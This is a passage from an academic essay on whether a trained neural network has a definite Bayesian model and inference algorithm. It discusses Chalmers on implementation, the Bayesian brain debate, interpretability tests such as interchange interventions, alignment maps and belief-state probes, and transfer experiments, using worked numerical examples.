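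The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every science goes beyond its evidence, and that Quine had given no good reason to treat translation as a special case. Quine's reason was that there is nothing more to meaning than what shows up in people's observable use of language. This is his counterpart of premise 2, and a philosopher who thinks that meaning also depends on what goes on in a speaker's head won't accept it. So Quine's example illustrates how there could be no fact of the matter, but it can do little to persuade someone who already doubts premise 2.

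### Can a rock run a program?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that there is no objective fact even about which computation a physical system performs. If they were right, the argument above would hardly be needed, because there would be no definite computation for the pairs to match.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's 1988 argument before answering it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for passing from one to the next. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock never repeats its exact physical state, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Its conditions in the seven successive minutes can be called s₁ to s₇. If "A" stands for being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" for being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock goes through ABABABA,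 as the automaton requires. Other labels would make it run any other automaton of this kind. Searle argued less formally that, under the right interpretation, his wall might be running the word processor Wordstar.

Chalmers replies that a system implements an automaton only if it would follow the rules in other circumstances too. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state with no label. The rules must also hold for states that never came up. If a rule takes C to D, something about the rock must make it true that it would have gone to D if it had been in C.

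He then shows that this reply isn't enough by itself. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial would meet its requirement for implementing any automaton without inputs. The requirement is harder to meet for automata with inputs, but a system can meet it by behaving correctly and recording every input it receives. Each sequence of inputs then leaves the system in a different physical state, and one can label that state with the state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers's example is a machine that outputs zero whatever its input. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements a second machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

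Chalmers's solution is to require the automaton's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of values the parts can take. Fake implementations are still possible, but each part would have to carry a record of all the others. A fake with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such a system shouldn't count as an implementation even if it could exist, and that his account needs a further condition to exclude it.

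This view is much harder to defend for a trained network than for a rock, because we can run the network on any input, its units are separate parts, and we can set a unit to a new value and observe the effect. The requirement about parts still matters, because a layer that preserves enough information about the input can serve as the record in Chalmers's example.

In the sensor example, Chalmers's conditions distinguish two networks that compute the same function. When the reading is 2, the shallow network's two hidden units output 1.5 and 0. The step-by-step estimates, 0.75 and 1.125, never appear, so this network doesn't run the three-step algorithm, whereas the three-stage network does. So there is a fact about which algorithm each network runs, and Putnam's argument gives no reason to doubt it. But Chalmers's conditions don't distinguish a noise variance of 1 from a noise variance of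 2, because both models require the same states and transitions.

Chalmers accepts that one system can implement many automata at once, and that which description we use may depend on our purposes. Each description is still objectively true or false of the system. So one can accept this limited role for our purposes and still hold that there are facts about which automata the system implements.

Some philosophers doubt that unused possibilities should matter. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could plausibly change its conscious experience. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* is a rejoinder to Chalmers. Maudlin's argument has little force for the question of which model a network uses, because it concerns what happens on a single run. A trained network computes a function of every possible input, and a model–inference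 pair has to match its responses even to inputs it hasn't received.

#### When the translation does the work

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson answers the rock argument differently. To choose chess moves with a waterfall, someone would need a program that encodes each chess position as a starting state of the water and decodes the final state into a good move. Aaronson conjectures that any such program could choose moves just as well without the waterfall, using similar amounts of time and memory, which would mean that the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess playing.

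Complexity theorists already guard against this. To show that one problem is at least as hard as another, they translate the second into the first. A translation powerful enough to solve the second problem by itself would show nothing about how hard the first is, so they allow only translations too weak to do that.

The precaution rules out the tide model, because the procedure paired with that model diagnoses patients just as well after the model is deleted. This is true even if the procedure applies Bayes' rule to every other model.

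But both sensor models pass the test. Translating one into the other only requires multiplying a few constants, which is far too little computation to perform the inference. The fancy model with trivial inference passes too, because the network already outputs the probability of each answer, and these outputs can be read as the model's conditional probabilities without elaborate translation. Applying the test to networks also takes some judgement. Complexity theory describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, but a trained network has a fixed size, so there is no sharp line between a translation that contributes a little to the inference and one that performs it.

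### The Bayesian brain

Neuroscientists and philosophers are having much the same argument about brains. In many experiments, people combine uncertain pieces of evidence almost as well as Bayes' rule allows. According to the *Bayesian brain hypothesis*, this is because neural circuits carry out statistical computations that combine prior knowledge with new evidence. Sceptics reply that the brain might only behave as if it carried out these computations.

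In *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), Colombo and Seriès recommend *instrumentalism* for now, which means using a Bayesian model to predict and organise the data without believing that the brain contains a prior or a likelihood. In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (2018), Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than its alternatives, so these virtues can't justify taking it literally. Both papers are about what the evidence warrants. On either view the brain might still be Bayesian, so they are closer to the ignorance claim than to the no-fact claim.

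Gładziejewski's *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit* reports a different objection, made by the philosopher Nico Orlandi. The traditional case for inference in perception is that many scenes could cause the same image on the retina, so the brain must use prior knowledge to decide between them. Orlandi cites research on recurring patterns in images of natural environments, which narrow down the possible causes more than this argument assumes. A visual system attuned to these patterns could respond correctly without searching through hypotheses.

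Orlandi's "as if" reading is therefore a claim about how perception works, and it could be false. One objection is that being attuned to what is common in the environment sounds rather like having a prior. Gładziejewski suggests a compromise, in which some mechanisms contain a generative model with separable parts, a bit like a map, and really infer the causes of their input. Other mechanisms merely have biases that suit the environment, and for those "prediction" is just a convenient way of talking. Gładziejewski also mentions Downey's view that the brain's "hypotheses" are useful fictions, which is the position in this debate closest to the no-fact claim.

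On the other side, Michael Rescorla defends realism. He accepts that Bayesian models vary widely in quality, but he thinks many are well confirmed, explain more than their non-Bayesian rivals and are approximately true. He also argues that realism explains more than the kind of instrumentalism that treats the models as tools "that we should not construe even semi-literally". An instrumentalist can say that people behave as if they had a certain prior, but a realist can explain why they behave that way by saying that they really have it.

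This is a reasonable argument against treating Bayesian models as mere summaries of behaviour, but it is weaker when two Bayesian models are equally good explanations. A realist about Bayesian inference still has to choose between the sensor with a noise variance of 1 and the one with a variance of 2, and the explanatory success of Bayesian models in general doesn't help with that choice.

#### Encoding and decoding

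Some of the disagreement involves two questions that people had treated as one. In *Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding*, Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues separate two things a neuroscientist might mean by saying that neurons represent a probability distribution. In *Bayesian encoding*, the brain has an internal model of what causes its sensory input, and its neurons represent an approximate posterior over the hidden causes in that model. In *Bayesian decoding*, which doesn't require the brain to have a model of images, the question is what an observer of the neural activity could conclude about something in the outside world, such as the orientation of a striped pattern.

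Many neuroscientists had treated two theories of the neural code as rivals. In one, spikes are random samples from a posterior. In the other, called a probabilistic population code, firing rates act as the parameters of a distribution. Lange and colleagues built a toy visual system in which both are true. Its internal model treats an image as a weighted sum of features plus noise. Each neuron stands for one feature, and its spikes are samples from the posterior over how strongly that feature is present. An experimenter then shows the system patterns with orientation s. If there are enough samples, the best conclusion about s from the spikes is

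p(s | spikes) ∝ g(s) exp(h(s) · r),

where r is the list of average firing rates, h(s) gives the weight of each neuron, and g(s) includes the prior over orientations. The logarithm of the posterior is a weighted sum of firing rates plus a term that doesn't depend on them, and that is what defines a linear population code. So the same spikes are samples with respect to the features and parameters with respect to the orientation.

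In the toy system, uncertainty about the features shows up as variability in the spikes, but uncertainty about the orientation doesn't, because the formula uses only average rates. An experimenter who made the orientation harder to judge and found no extra variability might wrongly conclude that the neurons weren't sampling. Lange and colleagues also regard near-optimal behaviour as weak evidence that the brain performs inference on an internal model, because neurons that encoded only a single best estimate of each feature, with no posterior over the features, would still form a linear population code for orientation.

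The toy system does not support the no-fact claim. Both descriptions of it are true because they concern different unknowns, and Lange and colleagues, in a revised abstract, call encoding and decoding "distinct, non-exclusive philosophies". The sensor models, however, disagree about the same noise, so they can't both be true of the same sensor. It makes sense to ask whether a fact is missing only when models conflict in this way.

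It isn't always clear which case applies. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) notes that studies rarely compare several neural coding schemes directly, and that it is often unclear how well the data exclude the alternatives. Differences in notation and unstated assumptions also make results harder to compare across papers.

### Conceptual handles in AI research

AI researchers sometimes describe a network in Bayesian terms while disclaiming any theory of its mechanism. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, treats a language model (a network that predicts text) as a sort of Bayes net. Its hidden states correspond to aspects of the world, and those states produce the text on the internet. The paper describes prompting as "back inference" from the text to the states that most likely produced it.

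One of their examples is a report that someone will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow. A good predictor should infer that the treasure was already there yesterday. In another, the network reads that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it might infer that he wants to go home to his family, but if it knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there has been an earthquake.

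A reader commented that the framing seemed "extremely strong" and that they didn't expect it to be true. Hubinger replied that he didn't expect the network to implement a Bayes net or literal back inference, and that both were "just conceptual handles for thinking about how a predictor might work".

This is a modest form of the purpose claim. Hubinger and colleagues point out that someone who knew only that a network had been trained on a prediction task would have no idea how it might behave on unfamiliar inputs. The Bayes net gives that person a way to guess. The guess has content because it can be wrong, for example if the network carries on as though the treasure had arrived in Toronto overnight. But a correct guess gives no reason to prefer one fitting pair to another.

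The reply doesn't cover another claim by Hubinger and colleagues, that language models "have some model of how the world works", from which they predict text. This claim is about what the network contains, and it could be true even if the network contains nothing resembling a Bayes net. Someone who hopes to read a network's beliefs needs this stronger kind of claim, because a model that exists only in the researcher's description gives them nothing to look for in the network.

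## The view that the network's internal computation settles it

According to the realist view, a model–inference pair is the right one for a network if its variables and steps appear inside the network. The three-layer sensor network meets this standard for three steps of inference with gain 1, since its successive layers compute 0.75, 1.125 and 1.3125 from a reading of 2. The one-layer network doesn't meet it, because it computes 1.3125 directly, without the intermediate values.

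If a diagnostic neural network does inference, its units should hold estimates about the diseases, and its layers should update those estimates as some inference algorithm would. Looking for units that match the diseases in a Bayesian network and connections that match its causal arrows would be a mistake. In both kinds of network, each node depends directly only on the nodes that feed into it, but the diagnostic network runs from symptoms to diseases, against the direction of the arrows. Finding a known algorithm at work on a huge Bayesian network would be real progress, even if nobody could make sense of the Bayesian network itself. People who build a diagnosis system directly from a Bayesian network already know which algorithm it uses, because they chose it.

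### Swapping one intermediate value

The number 1.125 could appear inside a network without affecting the output, so researchers also change internal values and observe the effect. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on one have the corresponding effects on the other. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test, the *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's after the corresponding swap.

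Take 2 as the base reading for the three-layer network and 4 as the source of the copied value. With a reading of 4, the successive estimates are 1.75, 2.625 and 3.0625. Now run the network on 2, but replace its second estimate, 1.125, with 2.625. The third layer still receives the reading of 2, so the algorithm predicts

(2.625 + 2)/2 − 0.25 = 2.0625.

The three-layer network gives 2.0625, which is unlikely to be luck because the ordinary answers are 1.3125 and 3.0625. In the one-layer network, the two hidden units output 1.5 and 0 for a reading of 2, and 3.5 and 0 for a reading of 4. Copying both values from the run on 4 into the run on 2 gives 3.0625, because it replaces everything the network computed from the base reading.

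*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A high score supports the algorithm only under the map that the researcher used, and the choice of map matters a great deal.

### Weights that come from a dictionary

Sometimes one can test a reading from the weights alone. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, trained networks whose layers have the form of inference steps. Sparse coding describes an input as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a fixed list, called the dictionary. It is the sensor problem with many hidden causes. The reading x is now a list of numbers, z lists the strength of each pattern, and the dictionary D has one column of gains per pattern. With step size 1/L, a step of iterative soft-thresholding is

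new z = soft(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L, λ/L),

where "soft" is the soft-thresholding function and Dᵀ is D with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying out gives

new z = soft(Wx + Sz, λ/L), with W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L.

Here I is the identity matrix. This update is one layer of a neural network with input weights W and a matrix S of recurrent weights, which act on the previous estimate. A learned unrolled network keeps this form for a fixed number of layers and learns the weights through training. Gregor and LeCun report that a learned version of another algorithm, coordinate descent, reached the same error as the original with a tenth of the computation.

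Training doesn't force W and S to come from the same dictionary. Since D = L·Wᵀ, they do only if

S = I − L·W·Wᵀ

for some positive number L. Suppose two causes contribute equally to one reading, so D = (1, 1), and let L = 2. Both input weights are then ½, and S has ½ on the diagonal and −½ off it. The negative entries make the causes compete. If the second cause already explains the reading, the first one's estimate falls, and vice versa. Now change one of the two −½ entries to 0, so that the second cause still suppresses the first but not the other way round. S is no longer symmetric, whereas W·Wᵀ always is. No dictionary and no L can produce these weights, so this network isn't doing iterative soft-thresholding of this kind for any model.

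Do trained networks satisfy the condition? Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, prove that a weaker one is necessary. Suppose that, without noise, the network's estimates converge to the true z as layers are added, uniformly over all bounded signals with few enough non-zero entries, and that the recurrent weights stay bounded. Then in the limit

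S = I − W·D,

where D is the true dictionary and each layer may have its own W and S. The input weights no longer have to be a scaled copy of Dᵀ. Each layer still compares the reading with the dictionary's prediction, x − Dz, but training can decide how to correct the estimate. Chen and colleagues checked this on a trained 16-layer network with 250 measurements and 500 possible causes. The gap between the two sides of the equation shrank towards zero in the deeper layers. Networks with the condition built in had fewer parameters and performed just as well at the final layer.

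This is good evidence for the realist. If the columns of W are independent, one can solve S = I − W·D for the dictionary, so the weights of a deep layer nearly specify how causes produce readings in the model. In the three-layer sensor network, W and S are both ½, which gives a gain of (1 − ½)/½ = 1. The evidence for a single prior is weaker, because the same theorem requires the thresholds to shrink to zero with depth, whereas soft-thresholding for a single Laplace prior with a fixed step size uses the same threshold at every step. Chen and colleagues interpret the changing thresholds as a sequence of values of λ, which would give the network one dictionary but a different prior at each layer.

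Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* that if a network from a large class of unrolled algorithms converges to the most probable z under a fixed Laplace prior, its last layers must be iterative soft-thresholding with learned step sizes. But in both theorems the architecture already has the form of the algorithm. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) also notes that Chen's conditions apply to a network expected to generalise to all sparse signals. A network that only has to do well on its training distribution could violate them.

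### Beliefs about hidden states

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no built-in inference algorithm. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An ideal predictor has to infer which state the machine is in, and its *belief state* η is the list of probabilities it gives to the hidden states. When it sees a symbol, it multiplies η by that symbol's table of transition probabilities and rescales the result to add up to 1, which is Bayes' rule again.

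One of their machines, called Mess3, has three states and emits A, B or C. Each state favours a different symbol, which it emits about 77% of the time. The predictor starts by giving the states equal probability. After one A, it gives the A-favouring state a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.075 each. A second A raises the 0.85 to about 0.97. If B comes second instead, the probabilities become roughly 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 for the states favouring A, B and C. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

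Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next symbol. At each position, the transformer passes 64 numbers, called the *residual stream*, from layer to layer. The researchers used linear regression to predict the three beliefs from these numbers, and the fractal appeared in a flat, two-dimensional slice of the activations. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

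For Mess3, however, the network's outputs already reveal the beliefs. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the A-favouring state, and the same relation holds for B and C with their own states. Anyone with accurate predictions could therefore calculate all three beliefs without examining the network's activations. The activations must contain this information if the network predicts accurately, although it is still a finding that they represent it linearly.

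Their other process is a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third that says whether the first two differ, then starts again. If the position in the block is known, the next bit has a 50% chance of being 1 both at the start of a block and after the first bit, but the sequences that can follow are different. The process has 36 belief states, many with identical predictions for the next bit. Shai and colleagues compared distances between pairs of these states in the transformer with the true distances between beliefs, and got an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). Distances between next-bit predictions gave only 0.31. The transformer therefore represented distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next bit. No single layer contained the full geometry, so the regression had to use all the layers together.

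A transformer can solve this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one that someone wired by hand. So we learn something from the trained network's internals that we didn't learn from its function. But Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updating.

The result also doesn't single out a model. As Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences. For example, we can split the A-favouring state of Mess3 into two copies that behave identically, with each visit going to the first copy with probability 0.3 and to the second with probability 0.7. The belief in the first copy is always 0.3 times the belief in the original state, so any linear map that recovers the three-state beliefs can be extended to recover the four-state ones. Shai and colleagues expect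 networks to learn the geometry of the minimal model, which is a sensible convention, but the regression fits both models.

#### Follow-up work

Later papers find the same geometry in more settings. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports it in recurrent networks as well as transformers. It also begins to address how the updating might work, by interpreting attention, which combines information from earlier positions in a transformer, as moving information around in the space of beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines the geometry for generalised hidden Markov models, in which a vector that predicts the future replaces an ordinary belief.

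*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) compares two candidate models. For some processes, the most compact generator uses the mathematics of quantum states, although the networks run on ordinary computers. In trained transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), the geometry of the activations matched this generator's belief states much better than those of a classical approximation with limited memory. Randomly initialised networks didn't show this geometry. Internal evidence can therefore favour one model over another. But the classical model only approximated the process, so the comparison wasn't between two models that make the same predictions.

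*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes work on transformers trained on constrained random walks. In these networks, one stage of the computation summarises the past and another turns that summary into predictions. Different versions of the task share the intermediate representation of the world. Such a network has something closer to a separate model than a network whose computation doesn't divide this way.

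Large language models are much harder to study, since nobody knows the true hidden states of the process that produces text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a pretrained language model for groups of features that form a simplex, the general version of the triangle. Such a shape can arise by accident when several features cover different regions of one variable and none of the points in between represents a mixture of beliefs. Only one cluster had support from both prediction and causal intervention. The evidence is limited so far, though this may partly reflect how hard the search is.

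### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. It has three recurrent layers and runs each three times (three "ticks") before every move.

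Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board, so their accuracy depended mostly on the network's own computation. Together the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. Routes seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and in some examples the agent dropped a blocked route for a longer one.

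They then designed levels with a short and a long solution, and added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to try to make the agent plan the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level using the long solution. The table gives the success rates for 200 levels of each kind, with randomly initialised probes for comparison.

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
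| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent walks the long way, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent walks the long way, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results vary a lot, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained probes clearly do better. This is stronger evidence than regression alone, because the plans change what the agent does. The network would be hard to describe as a table of stored moves.

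Bush and colleagues mostly found the procedure, though. By their definition, an agent that plans must predict the consequences of its actions, but it can do so with or without a world model. The probes show which way a box will go, but not where the network stores the rule that a box can't move through a wall. Perhaps the weights contain that rule only as a tendency for routes to spread along open squares. This is roughly the situation from the start of the section, where someone identifies the algorithm but the model it runs on remains unclear.

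### Too many explanations of one small network

The realist is right only if the correct pair appears inside the network and its rivals don't. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this on networks so small that they could try practically every explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

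They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is deleted, and found 85 perfect ones. On average, a circuit allowed about 536 consistent ways to interpret its units as logic gates such as AND or OR. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

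The XOR network was typical. Among many networks trained on simple logic gates, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match of the second kind, and none had exactly one interpretation of the first kind. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

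The totals overstate the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A circuit also only has to reproduce the network's answers with the rest of the network removed, and parts that normally share a job may each be able to do it alone. Two-input logic gates also offer little to test, and training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But the 159 matches include two different algorithms that both passed the causal test perfectly, which the realist can't explain as double counting.

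Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are fine if each lets us predict and control the network. That may well satisfy an engineer, but it can't satisfy a realist, because it gives up the claim that one explanation is the right one.

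### Maps that do the work

Information in a network is often spread over many units, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible transformation of a layer's activations, and then swap some of the transformed values. Sutter and colleagues go further by proving that if the map can be any reversible function, practically any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves that task.

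Their proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as text strings are;
- every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

With these in place, a powerful enough map can identify which inputs took part in a swap, because each input produces different activations. It can then determine what the algorithm would output and translate the swapped values into activations that make the network give the same output. The map has become a lookup table for the algorithm, much like the record of inputs that made Chalmers's fake implementations work.

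The experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. One task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear alignment maps on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and got perfect interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network with random weights, an algorithm for comparing pairs of inputs scored over 80%. These scores are for swaps that the maps hadn't seen in training.

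Not every match succeeded. An algorithm that copied its first input into an intermediate variable stayed at about 50% under every map tested, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. The theorem also guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Still, random networks can pass the test perfectly, so it is not much use for finding out what a trained network does.

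#### What could justify a restriction

The obvious reply is to restrict the maps. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the largest language model came close to a perfect score only when fully trained, and its score rose roughly along with its ability to do the task. So we can learn something about training from linear maps. There is also reason to expect them to work, because a unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. The next layer can therefore use linearly encoded information directly, whereas a complicated map may extract something that no later layer could.

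That is a reason to start with linear maps, but it doesn't prove that networks encode everything linearly, because later layers can also decode a non-linear encoding. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. It adds that nobody has found a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Most searches assume linearity, though, which weakens this as evidence that there are none. The same paper reports that some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others find them too restrictive.

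The one-layer sensor network shows how a linear map can be too permissive. Its hidden state is (1.5, 0) for a reading of 2 and (3.5, 0) for a reading of 4. Instead of copying whole units, copy only the component along a line at 25.4° to the first unit's axis. The hidden state moves to about (3.13, 0.78), and the output becomes

⅞ × (3.13 − 0.78) ≈ 2.06.

This is the answer the three-step algorithm gave when we swapped its second estimate, and the same angle works for every pair of readings above 0.5. A plain rotation therefore appears to locate the second estimate in a network that never computes it. The swap succeeds because it activates both hidden units together, which no real reading does. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about this sort of case. Critics objected that interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the method's defenders replied that the explanation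 can still be used to predict and control the network.

A wider range of inputs exposes the false match. With a base reading of −2 and a source of 4, the third step should give 0.0625, but the rotated swap gives about −0.27, and no other angle works for readings of both signs. So the realist needs both a restriction on maps and enough variety in the inputs and swaps to make the wrong explanations fail.

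*How does the brain compute with probabilities?* proposes that neural activity represents a probability distribution only if later computations use it as one, following the rules of probability. This standard doesn't depend on the form of the map. If containing the information were enough, the retina would already represent probabilities about everything one could infer from an image.

For Mess3, one could apply this standard to a recurrent network, which has to carry its beliefs from one symbol to the next. An experimenter would show the network an A, replace its belief with the one it would have had after a B, and then show it another A. If the network updates the new belief by Bayes' rule, it should give a probability of about 0.50 that the next symbol is A, compared with 0.76 without the replacement. A network that passed many such tests would be using these internal states as beliefs.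 But the four-state version of Mess3 predicts the same probabilities, so passing wouldn't show which of the two models the network performs inference for.

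## The view that behaviour under changed conditions settles it

A model usually determines the answers to more questions than the network was trained to answer, and two models that agree on the training questions often disagree on the others. So we may be able to find out which model a network uses by testing it where the candidates disagree. This doesn't require looking inside the network or choosing an alignment map.

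### One unit, two models

Suppose a class C is 1 or 0, and each of two features is present or absent. The features are independent given the class. In Model 1, C = 1 has probability 0.5, and each feature is present with probability 0.8 if C = 1 and 0.2 if C = 0. In Model 2, C = 1 has probability 289/353, and each feature is present with probability 16/17 if C = 1 and 1/2 if C = 0.

In Model 1, the odds of C = 1 start at 1:1. Each present feature multiplies them by 4 and each absent feature divides them by 4, so two present features give 16:1, one gives 1:1 and none gives 1:16. In Model 2, the odds start at 289:64. A present feature multiplies them by (16/17)/(1/2) = 32/17, and an absent one by (1/17)/(1/2) = 2/17. Two present features therefore give

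289/64 × 32/17 × 32/17 = 16,

and the other two cases also come out the same as in Model 1. Both models give posteriors of 16/17, 1/2 and 1/17. A single logistic unit with two weights of ln 16 and a bias of −ln 16 computes them exactly.

The models disagree about nearly everything else:

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is C = 1 before anyone checks the features? | 50% | 81.9% |
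| How common is the first feature? | 50% | 86.1% |
| How likely is C = 1 if the first feature is present and nobody has checked the second? | 80% | 89.5% |
| How likely is C = 1 if the first feature is absent and nobody has checked the second? | 20% | 34.7% |

We can't use the unit to answer any of these questions until we choose a number to enter for an unchecked feature, because both of its inputs need a number. That choice determines which model the unit matches. Entering 0 would mean that the feature is absent. Entering 0.5 gives exactly Model 1's answers for every combination of checked and unchecked features, and entering about 0.77 gives exactly Model 2's.

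Changing the prior also does little to distinguish the models. If the odds of C = 1 double and the features keep their probabilities within each class, the posterior odds double in both models, as they do in any other model whose exact posteriors match the unit's. The models' predictions differ only if the new rate itself is given. If half of all cases now have C = 1, for example, nothing has changed under Model 1, so a case with one feature present still has a 50% chance of C = 1. Under Model 2, the prior odds have fallen by a factor of about 4.5, so the chance is now 18%.

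Now take a larger network that does have an input for "not seen", and suppose it gives odds of O to 1 when it sees only that the first feature is present. If we assume that the features are independent given the class and equally informative, this one answer determines the whole model:

P(feature present | C = 0) = (O − 1)/15, and the prior odds are O²/16.

Odds of 4 give 0.2 and 1, as in Model 1, and odds of 8.5 give 0.5 and about 4.5, as in Model 2. But if the features may depend on each other, the answer of 80% requires only that the second feature is present in 68% of the cases that have the first. Any table of feature frequencies with this property also gives 80% when combined with the network's usual outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states the general rule that asking more questions can only help identify an explanation, while allowing more candidate explanations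 can only make it harder.

### Bayesian transfer

Psychologists faced this problem with people before it arose for large networks. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is necessary for the claim that perception is Bayesian inference but is weak evidence for it. They show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine perceptual cues almost optimally. They propose stronger criteria, called transfer criteria, which test whether someone can handle a new task in a familiar environment, or a familiar task in a new environment, without further learning.

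*Bayesian transfer* means recombining a prior, a likelihood and a loss function that were learned separately. Suppose a system has worked in two clinics. In the first, 1% of patients have the disease, and a cough multiplies the odds by 9. In the second, 10% have it, and the system uses a blood test whose positive result multiplies the odds by 27. The first clinic then starts using the blood test. The prior odds there are 1:99, so a positive test gives 27:99, or a 21% chance of disease. A system that had only stored answers to the old cases would have no answer for this one, but a system with a separate prior and likelihood could multiply them.

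The new answer also shows which prior the system has. In the altered cough model, half of all patients cough and 4.2% have the disease. A coughing patient still has a 1/12 chance of having the disease, but a patient with a positive blood test now has a 54% chance. So transfer can distinguish two models that agreed on every case the system was trained on.

Changing the loss function is a weaker test. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, give the example of someone looking for their bicycle at a station. If a car blocks the way to the right, turning right becomes a bad idea wherever the bicycle is. Someone who has learned only which way to turn for each view of the station must learn again, whereas someone who has a probability for each location can keep these probabilities and change only how they choose. The test shows whether a system computes a probability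 at all, but it can't distinguish Models 1 and 2, because they give the same probabilities for complete cases and so recommend the same actions under any loss function.

Networks often pass the test with a new loss function. Koblinger and colleagues point out that a deep network trained with the usual classification loss has something close to a posterior over the classes in its last hidden layer. They call such a system *task-dependent*, because it represents uncertainty only about the quantity it was built to report. A *fully Bayesian* system would represent uncertainty about all the hidden causes in its model, so it could still answer if the question changed from where the bicycle is to where the exit is.

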